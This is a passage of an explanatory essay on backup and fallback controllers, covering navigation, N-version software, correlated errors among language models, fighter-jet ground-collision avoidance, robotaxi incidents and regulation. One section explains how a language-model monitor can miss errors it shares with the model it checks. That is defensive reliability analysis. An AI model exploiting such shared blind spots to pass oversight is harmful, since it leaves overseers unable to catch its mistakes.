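Outside physical machines, the basic ingredients for a fallback controller are usually missing. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), foundation-model systems have more and more safety checks but typically lack a certified region of operation and a verified fallback. A car's stopping distance can be calculated from physics, but no comparable formula shows which chatbot replies leave time to correct a mistake. An AI agent can't take back a harmful email, just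 as the pancreas controller can't take back excess insulin, and nobody can simulate the email's reader the way engineers can simulate a patient's response to insulin.

Some recent work divides the labour as Simplex does, but without its formal guarantees. In *ADMITBench* (2026), which is a way of testing models, a language model proposes advice for an industrial plant, and a separate evaluator decides whether the advice is admissible and names the first check it failed. *GURU* (2026) is closer to the original design. It places learned agents above validated programs, such as an algorithm for avoiding other aircraft, with a rules engine between them as the monitor. This is possible because engineers in those fields already had programs they trusted to do the job.

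## Do the primary and the backup fail independently?

Usually they are only partly independent. A wound chronometer and a satellite receiver break down for almost entirely different reasons, but many officers now time their star sights by the receiver, so their backup depends on the primary. AI models from rival companies often give the same wrong answer. Even a small overlap in how two systems fail can affect the chance of a double failure more than the quality of either system does, and nobody can detect the overlap by studying one system alone.

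### Star sights timed by GPS

In July 2016 Doug Taggart, a former Coast Guard officer, sailed from Bermuda to Virginia on the Coast Guard's training ship *Eagle*. The Coast Guard Academy had gone back to teaching celestial navigation because GPS might fail. Taggart reports in his newsletter article *Time* that the ship had no chronometer, and that the cadets took the time for their sights from the electronic chart display, which got it from GPS. When he pointed this out, he was told that they didn't look at the latitude and longitude, but their sights still depended on GPS for the time.

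RNT Foundation's *Maritime Academies Teach GPS-Free Navigation… that Requires GPS* (2016) reports the same thing on Navy and merchant ships. In the forum thread *The C-Nav Backup Conundrum*, the mariner who started the discussion describes it as normal practice, and Liubarets says many ships no longer carry a chronometer because GPS provides accurate time. Their accounts agree, although all three want better backups and none of them counted ships.

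The reply to Taggart was partly right. A spoofer can shift a ship's reported position a mile by changing signal arrival times by a few millionths of a second, whereas the clock must be four seconds wrong to shift a star sight that far. In the Royal Institute of Navigation's survey, far fewer respondents reported trouble with clocks than with AIS. A sight timed by GPS would probably have been accurate in many of those incidents, but not all.

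| What goes wrong | Satellite receiver | Sight timed by a wound chronometer | Sight timed by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | No position | Works | Works only if the display's clock keeps good time without a signal |
| Spoofing that also falsifies the time | False position | Works, unless an officer has "corrected" the clock to the false time | False position |
| Loss of all electrical power | No position | Works | No time |
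| Cloud | Works | No sight | No sight |
| Fire on the bridge | Probably lost | Probably lost | Probably lost |

A chronometer also depended on an outside signal when officers checked it against radio time, but they could manage without the signal for days. If the station went off the air, they still had the clock's last known error and its rate. Even if the clock then strayed from that rate by half a second a day, the ship's calculated position at the equator would take eight days to be off by a mile. A cheap quartz watch can do the same job, and mariners in the forum thread describe checking one against the WWV time signal once or twice a day.

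In 2022 the US Navy tested celestial navigation by sailing the assault ship USS *Essex* more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to the San Diego area in six days, without GPS or electronic navigation systems. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, the ship was on average two miles off its track and never more than about five. Sailors in another compartment monitored its position on GPS and had orders to intervene if it strayed ten miles off.

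Cloud, which is not a problem for satellite navigation, twice left the *Essex* without a fix for more than 15 hours, according to the officers' account quoted in *Navigating by the stars* (Braverman, 2025). At the ship's average speed, that is about 190 miles on dead reckoning alone. But jamming does not cause cloud, so the two would seldom coincide except by chance.

### What a small overlap costs

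Suppose a primary and a backup each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If they fail independently, both will fail once in every million times (0.001 × 0.001).

Suppose 5% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both. This shared cause produces 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 50 double failures per million demands. The remaining failures can still coincide by chance, which adds 0.00095 × 0.00095, or about 0.9 per million. The total is about 51 per million, roughly fifty times the rate for independent systems.

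| Share of failures with a common cause | Double failures per million demands | Primary failures that the backup covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 11 | 98.9% |
| 5% | 51 | 94.9% |
| 20% | 201 | 79.9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0% |

With a 5% overlap, the backup still covers about 95% of the primary's failures. An owner using the break-even condition to decide whether to keep the backup should therefore lower its value by only about 5%. The overlap affects a safety claim far more. A regulator who approved the machine expecting it to fail once in a million demands would have accepted fifty times the intended risk.

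Improving the backup itself hardly helps. If engineers make its separate failures ten times rarer, the rate at which both systems fail falls only from 50.9 to 50.1 per million. If they instead cut the share of failures common to both from 5% to 1%, the rate falls to 11 per million.

Measuring the overlap by testing is slow. By the rule used earlier for clean records, it would take three million demands without a double failure to show with 95% confidence that double failures occur in fewer than one in a million demands. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the much lower failure rates that life-critical software needs.

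### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Duplicating machinery protects well against wear, because two pumps or two clocks seldom wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this protection does not automatically carry over to software, where the concern is design faults.

Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then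 ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed in all of the same cases. If the Virginia program had been the primary and the California program its backup, the backup would have failed every time it was needed.

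About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but not with the computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because they had already cleaned it up after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

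Supporters of writing several versions objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing the work inaccurately. The original experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson accepted that several versions might still be more reliable than one. They rejected only calculating the benefit as if the versions failed independently.

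Two programs with no shared fault can still tend to fail together, because the same cases may be hard for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on its own random tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands. Both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the hard demands, or once in 10,000 demands overall. That is a hundred times the one in a million found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

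### A backup simple enough to be perfect

A very simple backup can avoid this problem. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed a pair in which either system can bring the machine to a safe state. The complex primary fails on a share *p* of demands. For the backup, they did not ask how often it fails. They asked how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail at its safety task, and that probability is *q*. The argument has four steps:

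1. The pair can fail only if the primary fails and the backup has a fault, because a backup without faults always works.
2. Assume the worst about a faulty backup, namely that it fails every time the primary does.
3. The backup either has a fault or does not, and this is the same on every demand. If *p* and *q* are known, a primary failure on a hard demand therefore says nothing about whether the backup has one.
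4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the pair fails on at most *p* × *q* of demands.

The idea came from Littlewood's work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and uses no software.

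Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the calculation with *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, which gives a bound of one failure in 100,000 demands. They then add a term *C* for causes common to both systems:

chance that both fail ≤ *C* + *p* × *q*

With *C* also at one in 100,000, the total is about two in 100,000. If engineers improved both *p* and *q* to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000. British guidance for nuclear plants recommends that assessors claim a probability of common-cause failure no lower than one in 100,000.

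The bound is lower for a simple backup than for a complex one that merely differs from the primary. Engineers can lower *q* by keeping the backup small and proving mathematically that it meets its specification, and a proof covers the hard demands as well as the easy ones. A second complex program almost certainly has a fault somewhere, however differently it was written, so its *q* is close to 1 and the bound guarantees no more than the primary's own reliability. The pair may be much more reliable than that, but engineers can find out how much only by measuring it.

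The argument still assumes that the specification is right, since a proof against a wrong specification is no help, and that someone can put a number on *q*. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience of doing so. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses a further difficulty, that an assessor's doubts about the two systems may be linked. An assessor who watches the primary fail a test may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what both systems were supposed to do. The bound also covers only failures to act, and not needless shutdowns, which add up across the two systems.

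An emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows what *C* can contain. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The active fuel computer was sending correct commands to the pumps, but a fault kept them from arriving. A separate device monitored the fuel and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, and it had not registered them as failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the loss of both the main system and the independent warning to a mistaken idea of when a fuel computer is healthy.

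### What two AI systems can share

The same reasoning applies to a learned controller and its fallback. The table lists the most likely common causes.

| Shared part | How one fault can reach both | How engineers can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Glare blinds the camera that both use | Give the fallback a different kind of sensor |
| Power | One blown fuse stops both computers | Fit a second battery and separate wiring |
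| Network | Both wait for an answer from a remote server | Run the fallback on the machine itself |
| Training data | Both learned from the same wrong examples, or neither saw a rare situation | Use a fallback that does not learn from data |
| Base model | Developers adapted both from one model, and both inherited its errors | Use an unrelated model, or none |

*Synergistic Simplex* separates the fallback's perception from the learned system's. Its safety layer uses lidar and a fixed geometric method that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which depends on the obstacle's distance. The method can't tell a lorry from a wall, but stopping the car doesn't require that distinction.

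The design also lets the safety layer use one learned result, the position of the lane markings, although safety standards normally forbid using learned results there. One condition for this exception is that neither the lane detector nor the learned obstacle detector uses the other's output. This stops an error in one from passing to the other, but both may use the same sensors, so a dirty lens could still cause errors in both.

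### How often AI models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. On a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement above chance is unsurprising because some wrong answers look right to everybody, but such an answer is itself a common cause of failure, much like the cosines in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

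The agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. One of Meta's models that can read images, built on a related text-only model, gave the same wrong answer as another model from that family 97% of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had made them, so buying the backup from another company does not ensure that it fails independently.

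The overlap was larger still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Forecasting gave a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The three pairs of models averaged 0.77 on a scale where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

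Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models writing the programs. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs then ran a million cases without failing. The other 21 tended to fail together. Two or more failed in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently.

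Most of the faulty programs had trouble finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in every language and in programs by several companies' agents. Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs of faulty programs by different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

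Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three using its majority answer. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two sound programs can always outvote it. Voting did not correct the geometry mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved 24% of the expected gain. Asking a model to solve the problem in an unconventional way made almost no difference.

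The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This makes a fallback less useful, because it takes over mainly in unusual situations.

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, and the evidence conflicts on whether better models will fail more independently. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had fewer failures in common with other models. Both may be right, because Kim's team measured how often models gave the same wrong answer and Nogueira's measured how often they failed the same test. But even the least similar pair of models in the programming study failed together more often than expected by chance.

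### Does a second learned model count as a backup?

A second AI model is a backup in the loose sense that it is kept in reserve. If it runs on separate hardware, it can take over when the first model crashes, is corrupted by an update or is cut off by a supplier outage. It can also catch some of the first model's mistakes. But the two models' failures can't be assumed to be independent, so multiplying their failure rates isn't a sound way to estimate how often both fail. Littlewood and Rushby's bound doesn't support a lower estimate either, because it depends on the chance that the backup never fails, and a model almost certainly fails on some input.

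The overlap might be smaller if the second model had an easier job. A fallback in a car, for example, may only have to stop safely. It is reasonable to hope so, but none of these experiments tested it, because in all of them the models answered the same questions.

A second model is riskier as the monitor. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, partly because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A monitor with this flaw would leave the primary in control when both made the same mistake.

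Black-Box Simplex shows how a learned backup can still be safe, because its monitor checks every plan before the machine follows it. If that check is sound, a mistake shared by the primary and backup networks does no harm. No such check exists for an AI agent that sends emails, so a second model that reads the drafts is only an extra filter. Before relying on it, the agent's owner should test both models on difficult cases and count how many bad emails get past both.

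## How have fallback controllers performed in service?

The F-16 fighter's fallback controller has the best record, and the aircraft's maker credits it with saving 13 pilots. Fallbacks in driverless cars have done worse. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while carrying out its fallback, and in December 2025 a Waymo car that could not move on by itself held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The F-16's fallback has one manoeuvre for one kind of emergency, while a car's has to choose between several, and the right choice in one situation can be harmful in another.

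### Pulling up an F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, as Hobbs and colleagues recount. The unconscious student could not respond to the recorded altitude warning in the cockpit or to the instructor, who radioed three times from another aircraft for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

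This is the Simplex idea with a human pilot as the primary controller. The system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot flies as usual until the predicted path is about to touch the ground, and then the system carries out the manoeuvre.

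The height it needs can be estimated in much the same way as a car's stopping distance. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second (about 490 knots), so that it loses 177 metres of height every second. Roughly one of the five g cancels gravity, which leaves about 39 m/s² to bend the path upwards:

radius of the pull-up = 250² ÷ 39 ≈ 1,600 metres

height lost = 1,600 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 470 metres

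If the jet is upside down and needs a second to roll upright first, it loses about another 177 metres, so the system must act at about 650 metres.

It must not act much earlier, though. The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to get in the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, describes the second requirement by saying that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions." This order makes sense even for a safety device, because the system can't save anyone if annoyed pilots have had it switched off.

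In the dive above, the test pilots' limit of 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 265 metres of height. Errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path all have to fit within that margin, or the system will act too late or annoy the pilot. A badly wrong position could also make it check the aircraft's path against the wrong part of the map. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override the system.

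The Air Force began fitting its automatic ground collision avoidance system in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The first was making a steep strafing attack when the system took over "at the very last possible second". The total has since risen, and published counts differ because their publishers updated them at different times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts include one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one aircraft was a two-seater.

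*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that crashes in which pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground accounted for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, which would be nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. That is a developer's estimate of what the system could do. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin both count saves, but neither also reports how many false pull-ups occurred or how many crashes the system failed to prevent. The saves are still good evidence, because it is hard to see how an unconscious pilot diving at the desert would otherwise have survived.

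The laboratory and its partners have since also put the technology on the F-35, and expect it to protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft eventually. But avoiding the ground suits a fallback unusually well, because the ground stays where the map shows it and climbing away is nearly always right. A car surrounded by traffic and pedestrians has no comparably safe direction to take.

### A rule-based stack beside a learned one

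Some production cars now pair a learned driving model with conventional software. DRIVE AV, which the chip company NVIDIA supplies to Mercedes-Benz, debuted in the new CLA. It contains two "stacks", or complete chains of software from sensor data to driving decisions. A neural network trained end to end does the core driving, and a parallel "classical" stack of conventional software adds redundancy and guardrails. The new S-Class, which Mercedes presented in January 2026, has the same pairing.

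The classical stack has its own perception and planning software, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified. This makes it more independent than a fallback that relied on the learned model's view of the road. Confusingly, NVIDIA uses the name "Halos" for both the classical stack and its whole safety programme, as Turing Post explains.

A third component chooses between the two. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* calls it a "policy and safety evaluator". Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in a January 2026 speech that the learned model drives when the evaluator is confident the model can handle the situation safely, and that otherwise the car goes back to the classical stack.

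On that description, the evaluator differs from a Simplex monitor, which checks whether the fallback could still rescue the car. An evaluator that judges confidence could let the learned model continue into a situation from which the classical stack can't recover, because a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. NVIDIA may well check both, but that is unclear from Huang's short account.

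Little public evidence shows how well the pairing works. The CLA earned a top safety score, which NVIDIA partly credits to the car's active safety features, but a crash-safety rating does not measure how reliably one driving stack takes over from another. Neither company appears to have published how often the classical stack takes over, how often it does so needlessly, or whether one dirty camera could mislead both stacks. The CLA also requires a human driver to watch the road and intervene when needed, so a good safety record would be partly due to the driver.

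### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with critical injuries.

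Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to examine the car's data, reported in January 2024 that the car had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. It therefore tried to get out of the traffic instead of staying where it was. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not recognise that a person was there. The car stopped short of the kerb because it detected a problem with its wheel speed.

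Pulling over is usually a better fallback than stopping in a traffic lane, but immediately after hitting a pedestrian, only driving on is worse. The car carried out the manoeuvre as its engineers had intended, but the decision to use it was wrong. That decision relied on the car's perception, which had already lost track of the woman, so this was also a common-cause failure. Any backup that accepted the same report of a side impact could have made the same choice.

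Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. In the recall filing, it estimated that without the change a similar crash could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such crash would be 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. Driving more miles was therefore a poor way to find this flaw. Engineers could have looked for it by working out what the car would do after each kind of collision if it mistook that collision for another kind.

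California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the car pulled over, but Cruise disputed this. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, also suspended the company. Cruise was later penalized for what it told the authorities, not for how its fallback worked. It paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting that it had submitted a false one.

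General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Occupy SF's *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout* points out that the suspension had left the San Francisco market largely to Waymo.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, some Waymo cars stood still because they had to wait too long for remote employees to confirm that they could pass traffic lights that had lost power. Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) replied two weeks later with records from the city's fire, emergency and transport services.

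| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arrive at the burning substation that caused the power cut, and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | City |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number | Waymo |
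| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo; it arrives 40 minutes late | City |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their units | City |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problem cars | City |

The two accounts differ about the early afternoon. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. That may be true of the fleet as a whole, but one car was in the way of the fire engines by 14:20.

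A queue can work well for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose Waymo has enough remote staff to answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented because, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote staff it has for each car.

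Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the commission's definition of a car needing outside help, an average of about two per car. The County Transportation Authority describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which overstates the number of cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. After more than 96% of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and somebody had to retrieve it manually after the other 60 or so.

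Those numbers are small for a robotaxi company, but they came when the city's emergency staff were handling about 40% more calls than the daily average. Dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The transport agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and it believes many more went unrecorded because staff were busy. It also says the harm the cars did is hard to separate from the harm the power cut did.

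If a car could not decide what to do, it sent a request to a remote employee, and if that failed, the city could call the hotline. Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline as well. Axios reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention the networks, so it is unclear how much the network outages contributed.

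Philip Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software, in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). He is partly right, because Waymo could have taken its cars off the road earlier. But engineers had designed the cars to wait for a person, so the number of people available was part of the fallback's design. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests.

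### What the regulators did next

The authorities don't seem to have published a formal finding on the power cut. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo about it and later requested details of the company's plans for major disruptions. In August 2026 the commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of California. San Diego's public transport operator had objected, citing the power cut. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled that objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for deciding whether the cars can operate safely on the road.

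The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others taking effect over several months. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that relate directly to what went wrong in San Francisco. Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. If local officials close off an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Companies must also report cars that become immobilised.

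Gridlock involving Waymo's cars returned on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the manual overrides "did not work as designed". ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) adds that Lurie wants companies to prove their systems can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had supported some of the city's biggest events successfully. The override is the last resort when the car, the remote staff and the hotline have all failed, so companies need to know that it works before a power cut or a large crowd makes it necessary.

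In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company paused freeway driving across the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### What the law requires of a fallback

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is permitted but not required. Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to requiring a safe state. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

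The Act originally applied these articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and both the Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates. The requirements would start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as software that screens job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers can probably plan on these later dates.

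Article 15 does not directly govern any of the machines in this section. Cars, civil aircraft and ships' equipment have their own EU safety laws, and the Act only obliges lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they add to those laws. It exempts military systems altogether.

UN Regulation No. 157, now in force, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. When such a system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the signal, with its hazard lights on and braking at no more than about 4 m/s². At the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop.

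The car therefore has to keep steering itself for more than half a kilometre after the system signals for help. After a severe failure, it may start to stop immediately, but it still needs working brakes and steering. The regulation does not require a separate controller for this. A manufacturer that uses a backup must explain to the approval authority how the car switches to it, how much redundancy there is, and the limits of the backup's effectiveness.

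In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving. The draft requires manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and to build vehicles that can bring themselves to a low-risk condition. Manufacturers again decide how to build the fallback.

The IMO's code for autonomous ships is voluntary for now, and the organisation does not expect a mandatory version to take effect before 2032. In the code's drafts, a "fallback state" is a condition that designers plan in advance for the ship to enter when it can no longer stay within the operating limits they set. They have to work out suitable states for each ship and its work.

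| Rule | What it requires when the system fails | Must the fallback be simple? | Must it be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience; a backup plan is optional | No | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The driver takes over, or the car stops itself | No | No general rule, but the maker must explain any backup's limits |
| IMO code for autonomous ships (drafts) | The ship enters a planned fallback state | No | No general rule |
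| California's 2026 rules | The company answers emergency services and clears its cars from closed zones | No | No |

Regulators have a reason not to prescribe the fallback's design. A rule requiring a simple fallback could force a car to stop in its lane when a more capable fallback could have reached the hard shoulder. Independence from the main system is easier to write into law, and shipping law already requires it of a ship's spare gyrocompass. None of the four rules in the table sets a comparable general requirement for the controller that takes over from an AI system.

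## Is a fallback for an AI system cheap and simple?

A power plant's fallback is often cheap and simple, because a few sensors and a hard-wired circuit can shut the equipment down. A car's fallback is harder to build because it must detect what is ahead as well as brake, and only the braking is simple. A language-model agent, which uses a model like those behind chatbots to carry out tasks with software, has several cheap fallbacks, but none of them can reliably tell whether the agent's work is good. Engineers would therefore often be unable to comply with a law that required a simple fallback for every AI system.

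The chronometer gives little support to the idea that backups are cheap and simple, because it was expensive for most of its history and its mechanism was always intricate.

### What the clock cost

In 1770 the London watchmaker Larcum Kendall delivered K1, a copy of Harrison's successful sea watch, for £450. That was a quarter of the £1,800 the navy paid for HMS *Resolution*, the ship it bought for Captain James Cook (Quill & Pad, 2024). The Board of Longitude, the government body that encouraged better navigation, then asked Kendall for a much cheaper design. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *K2*, the resulting watch was the same size as K1 but had a considerably simpler mechanism.

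Most naval officers still could not afford a chronometer. Ishibashi (2013), in *A Place for Managing Government Chronometers*, reports that Royal Navy ships carried them on only 28 voyages between 1770 and 1800.

Prices fell over the next century and a half. The American figures below come from Fitzgerald (2019), in *Times of the Trade*, and from JCK's *How Hamilton Watch Co. Won World War II*. The modern ones come from Lowings, in *Does a marine chronometer still have a place onboard?* None is adjusted for inflation.

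| Date | Timekeeper | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | Kendall's K1 | £450 |
| 1831 | English chronometer bought by the US Navy | $420 |
| 1885 | New chronometer from a New York maker | $225 |
| 1885 | Second-hand chronometer | $100–140 |
| 1942–45 | Hamilton Model 21 | $625, later $390 |
| 2023 | New mechanical chronometer by Wempe, a German maker | £46,400 |
| Recent | Quartz wristwatch | £30 |

Owners also had to pay for upkeep. In 1886 an American captain in Dublin sent a chronometer back across the Atlantic for repair because he did not want to risk an unfamiliar workshop. The shippers damaged it, and the repair cost $38, about a sixth of the price of a new one.

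Navies needed staff and buildings as well. By 1835 the British government owned 356 chronometers, which the Royal Observatory at Greenwich stored, checked and sent to the dockyards. The work took so much time that, as a later Astronomer Royal recalled, some Admiralty officials thought of the observatory mainly as "a place for managing government chronometers". In Washington in 1831, the one officer in charge of the US Navy's chronometers had to wind them daily and observe the stars day and night to check them. He asked for an assistant because nobody could do the work if he fell ill.

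A navigator also needs a sextant, which now costs more than the clock. A good metal one is between several hundred and a few thousand dollars. Practice costs even more, about $4,200 a year if two officers each spend an hour a week taking sights at $40 an hour.

### Hard to make, easy to check

A mechanical chronometer is driven by a coiled mainspring, which pulls harder when fully wound than when nearly run down. To even out the force, a chain runs from the spring's barrel to a cone-shaped pulley called a fusee. A balance wheel swings back and forth under a fine spring, and its swings regularly unlock the gears. Each time, the gears advance by one equal step and give the wheel a tiny push that keeps it swinging. The wheel also has to compensate for changes in temperature.

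Few workshops could make a marine chronometer. English and Swiss makers together produced only 300 to 400 a year before the Second World War, according to JCK. The US Navy's maintenance manual for the Hamilton chronometer was 95 pages long. When the driving cord of an early American chronometer broke at sea in 1819, nobody aboard had the skills or tools to mend it.

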